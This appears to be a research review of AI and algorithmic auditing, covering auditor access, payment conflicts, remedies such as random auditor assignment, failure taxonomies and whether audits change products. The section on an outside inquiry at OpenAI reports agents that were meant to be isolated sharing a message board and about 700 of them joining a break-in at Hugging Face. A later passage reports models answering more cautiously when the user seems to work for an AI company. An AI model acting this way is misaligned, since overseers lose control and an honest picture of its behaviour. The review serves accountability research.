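Only 56 of the 152 survey respondents (37%) had taken part in an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard present this as the share of "self-identified practitioners" who had done so, but the survey was also meant for advocates, regulators and academic researchers, so the figure doesn't show that most self-described auditors have never done an audit.

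The answers of those who had done audits are more useful. Forty-three of them said what they had needed and lacked:

| Unmet need | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems by a set date | 65% |
| Power to require changes before the system goes into use | 53% |
| Reports of harm after the system went into use | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
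| Permission to publish a report | 37% |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% |
| Contact with people who use the system or will do so | 35% |
| Contact with people who built or run the system | 23% |

The fourth row is the most surprising. An auditor who can't see a system's decisions can't calculate even a selection rate.

None of the first-party auditors surveyed lacked access they needed, but 58% of second-party auditors, who work under contract, and 50% of third-party auditors did. The survey reached at most 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so the difference between those two figures means little. Still, a contract evidently doesn't guarantee access. Contractors may also have felt the lack of access more because they were attempting deeper audits. Among all respondents, 74% disagreed that a bias audit could concentrate on outcomes and ignore the code, compared with only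 38% of third-party auditors.

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, mostly in North America, about the audit tools they used or built and the obstacles they met. They also catalogued 390 tools, including software, checklists and databases. Of these, 194 helped auditors set or manage standards and 126 helped them measure performance. Only 13 gave auditors a shared way to access proprietary models or data, and two helped them communicate results.

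The practitioners in Ojewale and colleagues' study often adapted existing tools or wrote their own. They had trouble obtaining good, uncompromised data, applying consistent standards and protecting the integrity of their audits. The researchers found many of them through their own professional contacts, so beginners and less connected auditors may have different problems. A count of tools is also a rough guide to what is missing, because the US government's face recognition tests are one entry among the 13 but cover many companies' algorithms.

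Both studies began before New York started enforcing its hiring law. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under that law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, even though employers needed the audits to comply. One likely reason is that the law makes the employer responsible for the audit, while the vendor often holds the data. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and Groves and colleagues identified four roles among people calling themselves auditors.

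### When the client chooses and pays

In an AlgorithmWatch interview from the early days of the field, Cathy O'Neil said that the owners of the worst algorithms would never hire her, a problem that arises before any audit begins. She said she had tried to sell audits to large companies that used hiring algorithms, arguing that they would be liable if something went wrong, but the companies didn't believe they would be.

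Surveyed auditors ranked cost and organizations' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees blamed lawyers, who reason that a company is safer if it doesn't know whether its model discriminates. The head of internal audit at one social media company said that companies avoid looking at their data because they would find a problem and then have to fix it.

Payment could also influence the audit itself. A client can hire a firm to test only the parts of a system that work well, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may soften its findings. Surveys measure this influence poorly, because few auditors will admit to softening a finding. The evidence that payment affects which systems get audited is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes what auditors conclude.

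Employees face similar pressure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google dismissed internal AI researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the head of internal audit at the social media company said that risk and compliance was both the safest place for an audit team and the worst, because the people who build models dislike hearing from that department.

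### When the answer is no

Outside auditors avoid these pressures but may not get access at all. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that decides whether records in different government databases belong to the same person. Its decisions can affect whether a family gets welfare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty was refused access and instead published its method and its human rights findings in 2024.

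The refusal left Amnesty with no way to measure the system's error rate. It isn't evidence that the system makes many mistakes, since an agency may refuse for privacy reasons. But researchers can't get around it by opening an ordinary account with a welfare database and entering test families, as they could by buying a subscription if LexisNexis turned them away.

Companies also have reasons to refuse auditors access. Goyal and colleagues note that even sending queries can help someone copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or defeat its safeguards. These risks can't justify refusing every kind of access, because companies already accept them from paying customers. But deeper access adds a lot to some audits and almost nothing to others, so auditors should also give a reason when they request it.

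Auditors who work without permission may take a legal risk. A journalist who collects data from websites said in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that the biggest barrier was "probably legal", because such work often breaks a site's terms of service. In 2014, Christian Sandvig worried that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could be used against auditors. He and other researchers later challenged the law in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that their research into online discrimination would not violate it. But other courts had taken different views, and the journalist still felt threatened by the Act.

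### Reports that nobody outside can read

Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Seven sent some documentation and four sent results. Several auditors said their clients' confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing anything. Yet 82% of survey respondents thought the law should require disclosure of at least the key results.

O'Neil told the researchers that clients wouldn't hire her if she demanded publication. In the earlier AlgorithmWatch interview, she said that ORCAA had produced only one audit with documentation meant for the public, for Rentlogic, and that the contract did not require Rentlogic to release it. HireVue later promoted ORCAA's audit of its hiring software, but people had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

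Selective publication can mislead even if every published report is accurate. Suppose clients commission 100 audits, and half of them find a serious fault. The clients publish 40 of the 50 favourable reports and five of the others. Someone who reads all 45 published reports will find a serious fault in 11% of them, although the true figure is 50%. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

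Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outsiders or contractors in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Under a stricter definition, they found ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

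Their search could have missed reports in local languages or on obscure websites, and Eticas, which sells audits, benefits if funders conclude that the world needs more audits. But doubling the number of audits found would still leave most known systems without a published one. Some of the audits they found tested something narrower than a government system. Three Indian studies, for example, examined commercial face or speech recognition services.

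Two of Eticas's three audits in Latin America remain unpublished. One is the child-welfare audit. The other, from 2020 and 2021, examined how a national employment service matched people to jobs, using records from a database of more than 25,000 job seekers. The Inter-American Development Bank published the third, on Robot Laura. That report also contained criticism, so the three cases don't show that clients suppress only bad news.

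Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and other funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. This could work where no regulator can require it, but the child-welfare report stayed unpublished even though the system's funder had pressed for the audit. Funders would also have to require publication, and put both requirements in the contract before anyone knew the results.

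### Remedies from older kinds of auditing

Raji and colleagues compare audit systems in fields that have had these problems for longer, such as finance, health and environmental protection. They look at who chooses the target and scope, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the report. Every system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, and nearly all had specific standards, but AI auditors often have neither.

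#### Letting somebody else choose the auditor

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues left half of 473 factories under that system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

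Under the old system, auditors commonly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Factories in the new system also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. An AI audit also involves more judgement than measuring a chimney's emissions, but much of a New York bias audit is arithmetic on a client's records, which a second auditor could repeat. The state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement suggests that checking audits again is worthwhile. The city could assign auditors from a list, charge employers a standard fee and recheck a random sample of audits.

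I think this is the most promising remedy, and it's odd that AI laws have largely ignored it. Its one obvious drawback is that a company could no longer choose the auditor who best understood its system.

#### An oversight board

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether those inspections affect audits by studying foreign companies listed in the United States, some of which had auditors in countries that barred the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The two groups of countries may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are more willing to report bad news when someone may check their work.

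A board that inspects AI auditors would need standards to judge their work by, but only 7% of the auditors surveyed in *Who Audits the Auditors?* used a standard framework and set of tools. Most respondents preferred several regulators, each with knowledge of its own industry, to a single central body.

#### Accreditation

Accreditation is the remedy California has come closest to adopting, with its planned register of auditors. In the survey, 75 people ranked it last among 13 regulatory options. Critics feared that it would become a rubber stamp, or shut out journalists and community groups that have found serious faults without accreditation.

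A competence test would exclude some bad auditors, such as those who can't calculate an impact ratio, but it wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite being one of the largest and best-qualified accounting firms in the world. Accreditation also needs an exemption for outsiders who test a public product without a contract, because they have no client to protect.

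#### Legal protection

A law could protect researchers who test systems in good faith from being sued or losing their accounts. Raji and colleagues list legal immunity and protection against retaliation among the privileges an audit system may grant. There is less evidence for this remedy than for assignment or inspection, since nobody has counted the audits that researchers abandoned because of legal threats. It would help most with products that the public can use. Amnesty would still have needed a right of access to examine Samagra Vedika.

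### Six days at OpenAI

The largest AI developers have recently begun to allow outside audits, and arguments over payment, access and publication have followed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels so that readers can tell a short inspection from a thorough one. A level 1 audit covers particular systems within a limited time. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own claims and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 would have to rule out significant deception by the company, and level 4 would also require continuous checks. The paper, published in January 2026, treated levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

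The first big test came that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the outside inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the inquiry.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They sent OpenAI drafts that pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The three investigators could not read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

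They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's influence over the inquiry clearly didn't prevent embarrassing findings. But it did shape what the investigators could find out:

- **Scope.** They had seven agreed questions, and OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that agents had been using such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Both were out of scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.
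- **Access.** Without being able to query the main model, they could read what it had done but not test whether it would do it again.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public one. METR states that, except where the report says so, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions.
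- **Payment.** METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

Auditors can worry about losing access even when companies don't pay them. In a footnote, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

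The inquiry is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, which a regulator or customer would probably most want to know. It was closest to level 1 as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because it was brief, concerned a single incident and relied on OpenAI to supply the records.

No law required OpenAI to allow even this much. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger California's reporting rules, which define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to let investigators run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

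### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour.
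2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

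The accord also leaves the third layer largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could claim to have complied whether it brought in several specialist teams for months or hired the firm that designed its controls to review a few of them. The objection is sound, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications.

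AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared eleven days before the accord. It says that evaluators placed inside AI companies should keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

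Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture may not meet the forum's condition about other business, since it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies.

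Some auditors doubt that anyone can stay independent while working inside a company every day. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless as none. Getting to know the staff that well probably carries some risk of getting to like them. Rotating the evaluators, as the Digital Services Act requires for platforms' auditors, would reduce that risk.

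Publication is also disputed. Amodei proposed letting Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions whatever the rule says. Letting a third party who has seen the full report rule on disputed redactions would at least take the decision away from the company.

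Inside access may even change how a model answers evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gave advanced models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account could get slightly more cautious answers than the public does. Evaluators can check for this by repeating some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

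## Which failures recur across audits, and what changes afterwards

An audit covers one system or a few, so researchers have begun reviewing dozens or hundreds of audits together to see which failures recur. Their counts are a much better guide to what auditors examine than to what goes wrong in AI systems generally.

### What auditors examine

In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) sorted 62 audits by the main problem they investigated. Twenty-nine concerned distortion, such as search results that favour one political party, and 21 concerned discrimination. Five concerned exploitation, the improper use of personal information or other people's content. The other seven concerned misjudgement, meaning wrong predictions or classifications, and all of them dealt with advertising or criminal justice.

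The number of audits that find distortion may partly reflect how easy search engines are to test, so distortion isn't necessarily the most common fault. Eighteen of the 29 distortion audits tested search, which anyone can query, but few researchers can obtain a hospital's risk scores.

The pattern has become stronger since. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms that the public can use. Every year since 2018, more than two-thirds of these audits have examined distortion. Google Search featured in 67 audits and YouTube in 31, but Instagram in only two. Just one of the 176 audits examined code, that of open-source news apps.

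A hundred of the audits covered the United States, four times as many as covered Germany, the next most covered country. About 75% used English, five used Mandarin Chinese, and none used Hindi, which has roughly 609 million speakers. A researcher in Delhi can query Google as easily as one in Boston, so difficulty of access can't explain this. Urman and colleagues searched only for papers in English, but a check in six other languages turned up no further audits.

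Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrongly credit the same review with finding that 84% of platform audits used Western samples. The figure comes from *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) and covers papers on all subjects at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

In the broadest review, Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with work by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaigners. Among academic studies of particular products, models or algorithms, about a third of abstracts mentioned bias and 14% mentioned accountability. Counting words is crude, but the result fits the reviewers' impression that academics usually stop once they have measured a problem.

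Most audits also test one component at a time, although many products join several. A hospital's record system might garble patient data before it reaches a model that works perfectly with clean data. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) searched 4,259 documents for audits that cover such connections, and only 58 qualified. About two-thirds of those proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Forty of the 58 assessed technical performance, but only six assessed whether the parts were compatible, and only four assessed whether anyone had clear authority over the system. Many equated a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole product. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed any audits of the AI agents that companies have adopted since then.

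### Two classifications of failure

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that companies, policymakers and even critics tend to assume that AI products work, and then debate whether their use is ethical. To challenge that assumption, they took a database of more than 800 controversies, selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four classes:

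- *Impossible tasks.* Nothing in a photograph of a face could reveal whether someone is a criminal. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data don't exist, such as a complete record of where crimes occur.
- *Engineering failures.* Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors. This class also includes poor design and missing safeguards.
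- *Failures after deployment.* Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches. Changed conditions and deliberate attacks can also make a working system fail.
- *Communication failures.* ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that dozens of accountants did mostly by hand. Amazon promoted its face-recognition service with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, but after a critical test it said that police should use 95% or 99%.

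One design failure shows how much damage an unchecked system can do. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken the test for somebody else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check the results. Experts later estimated error rates from 1% to 30%. If these rates are the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, ETS wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,200 tests.

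Galdon Clavell and Magaard offer a shorter list, based on Eticas's own work. They describe four patterns:

1. A model predicts a convenient proxy instead of the thing its users care about.
2. A claim about performance collapses once somebody considers how rare the predicted event is.
3. A model scores people unlike those in its training data.
4. Differences between groups persist after developers remove protected attributes, such as ethnicity.

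They call these patterns cross-cutting, but their summary of the evidence lists all four under a single system, the child-welfare model. Other auditors' findings are better evidence that the patterns recur. The American health score used cost as a proxy, Rotterdam's training data contained very few young people, and Amsterdam's first model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often even though the city had left out nationality. Geolitica's burglary forecasts show how poorly predictions can perform when the event is rare.

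An auditor of a risk score will probably find the Eticas list more useful, because each pattern suggests a specific check. But the list omits hidden human labour, missing safeguards and deliberate attacks, all of which Raji and colleagues include. Their cases end in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, so they have no separate category for invented citations or medical findings. They also exclude failures caused by a system's surroundings, so neither classification clearly covers a system that works as designed but that staff ignore, like Robot Laura's screen or the crime forecasts in Plainfield.

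### Which designs can find which failures

The table combines the two classifications with cases from earlier sections. "Inside inspection" means access to a system's code, data or staff, and "compelled records" means documents and testimony that an authority can demand. The ratings are judgements for a competent auditor with enough data.

| Failure | Example | Controlled test | Comparison with outcomes | Inside inspection | Compelled records |
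|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy below the claim | Epic's first sepsis model | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong target | American health score | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Few correct alerts because the event is rare | Geolitica | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| People unlike the training data | Rotterdam's welfare model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias after removing protected attributes | Dutch student-grant profile | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
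| Unstable results | Crystal's personality scores | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Code that departs from the rule | BOSCO (suspected) | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden human labour | Presto | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Staff who ignore the output | Robot Laura | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |

An auditor who relied on paired tests would have reported no discrimination in the fifth row's case. The Dutch profile did not use ethnicity, so changing only a student's ethnicity would have left the score the same. To find the disparity, an auditor needs statistics on real students, whose education and distance from their parents differ between groups.

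Reading the code also has limits. X, formerly Twitter, has published part of the code that ranks its posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) says the release omits the ranking models and the settings used in production. The researchers could work out what the published code would do, but not which parts were running, how often, or with what effect on users. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the algorithm changed every 24 to 48 hours, yet the public version has had only two substantive updates since its first release.

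Auditors can often learn more by combining two designs than by using either alone. For example, an inspector might find a rule in X's code that demotes certain posts, which someone testing only with fake accounts might never have thought to look for. The code alone could not show whether the rule was active, so the inspector might then use fake accounts to test whether those posts appear less often.

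### Why nobody knows how many systems fail

A failure rate calculated across audits would mean very little, because auditors usually choose systems they already suspect. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, picked its nine government algorithms based on risk. The 283 cases in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* were chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how many other systems work.

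Selective publication distorts the record further, in both directions. A journalist who finds nothing wrong with a system has no story, and a company that commissions an audit has reason to withhold a bad result. To take an invented example, suppose a country has 1,000 systems, 200 of which have a serious fault. Outside auditors pick 50 that look suspicious and find a fault in 30. They publish all 30 of those audits but only five of the 20 clean ones. Readers of the published audits will see a failure rate of 86%, although the true rate is 20%.

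Medical researchers have faced the same problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded trials of heart treatments, in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before researchers had to register their plans to 8% afterwards. Other changes in medicine over those years may explain part of the fall, but registration makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result or change the question after seeing the data. Auditors could register their plans too, as Magesh and colleagues did for their test of legal research tools.

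Nor does anyone know the total number of systems. The researchers who counted public-sector algorithms in Latin America often could not tell whether a system was still in use, and the Dutch count covered only AI. There is no comparable list for private companies.

Even with a complete list, the rate would depend on what counts as a failure. Eticas found material risks in all thirteen of its short assessments. If every system has such risks, auditors can't use their presence to tell a good system from a bad one.

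A national audit office could measure the failure rate for one country's public sector. It would list every automated system that affects decisions about people, including fixed rules and spreadsheets. It would then draw a random sample, taking extra systems from high-stakes areas and adjusting for this when calculating the rate. Before testing each system, the auditors would record what its owner or vendor claims for it and define what would count as a serious failure. They would need a legal right of access to records and staff, and they would have to publish every result.

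A simple random sample of 400 systems from a long list would give the failure rate to within about five percentage points. In the Netherlands, even a sample of 100 of the 433 AI systems would have given the rate to within about nine points. Missing results would matter more than sample size. If auditors could examine only 280 of the 400 systems and found that 84 failed, the failure rate among those examined would be 30%. The rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 21%, if the other 120 all worked, to 51%, if they all failed.

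The office should also report how many people each failing system affects, because a fault in one national benefits system can do more harm than faults in 50 small ones.

### Does anything change?

Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to a documented consequence, such as a change to the product, a fine or a ban. The impact of academic studies was often unclear. They judged that journalists had the most effect, and credited them with, for example, ending an American algorithm for allocating livers that had favoured rich, urban patients. Among campaigners and non-profit lawyers, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against Idaho's disability cuts, and the British group Foxglove helped to reverse the use of an algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams.

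The comparison favours journalists because the reviewers gathered academic papers in bulk but examined only two news organisations, ProPublica and The Markup, both famous for this work. Academic studies may also take years to have an effect. Still, the reviewers' explanation for the difference is plausible. They found that audits achieved more when they named a particular company and made a specific demand, which journalists and campaigners do more often than academics.

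#### Companies that Gender Shades named

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best measurement of change. It repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on products from the three companies named in the original audit, and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of darker-skinned women whose gender each product misclassified.

| | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
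|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the audit had improved greatly, with the largest gains for the group their products had served worst. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5%, but it counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer.

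The two blank cells weaken the case that publicity caused the improvement. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% in May 2017, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, slightly more than IBM's did, even though the audit hadn't named the company. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and all the companies may have been getting better. The unnamed companies also differed from the named ones in ways that could matter. The researchers chose Kairos because it had taken a public interest in the first audit, and Amazon because police were using its product.

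The audit probably hastened the improvement, though nobody can calculate by how much from these figures. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, and all three named companies released one within about six months. The researchers had not given anyone the test photographs, so the companies are unlikely to have simply trained on them. But the original paper explained how to build a similar set, and IBM did so.

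A drawback of the improvement was that, to make its training data more diverse, IBM collected faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users could not have known that they were contributing to face recognition.

In June 2020 IBM withdrew from the face-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to the police, at least for a time. These decisions are even harder to credit to the audit, because they followed mass protests against racism in policing.

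#### Abandoned systems and accepted recommendations

Some organisations stop using a system altogether. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examines how this happens and concludes that large audits aimed at a particular system were highly effective in getting it abandoned. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. But a study of abandoned algorithms can't show how many others stayed in use after an equally critical audit.

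The order of events can rule out some explanations for a change. Rotterdam paused its welfare model before journalists published their analysis, so the articles can't have caused the decision. After ORCAA audited its software, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues point out that it acted only after a privacy group had complained to the FTC.

Outside pressure can start with users rather than professional auditors. Verma and colleagues describe how Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's image-cropping tool often favoured white faces over Black ones. The users ran their own public experiments, and Twitter later carried out an open audit of the tool.

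Even when a developer fixes its product, customers may keep the old one, as many hospitals did with Epic's first sepsis model.

Government auditors usually publish an agency's reply to each recommendation, which outsiders can check. But agreeing to a recommendation takes little effort, and agencies can accept only the easy ones. New York's state comptroller could learn more from repeating its test calls to the city's helpline than from the consumer agency's promise to improve.

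An experiment could separate the effect of publicity from ordinary technical progress. Researchers could audit 40 similar products and send each company its results privately. They would publish the results for a random half of the companies immediately, then retest all 40 products a year later before publishing the rest. If the named companies had improved more, publicity would be the likely reason. The delay would leave some customers uninformed for a year, so the design would suit products with minor faults better than ones that could injure somebody.
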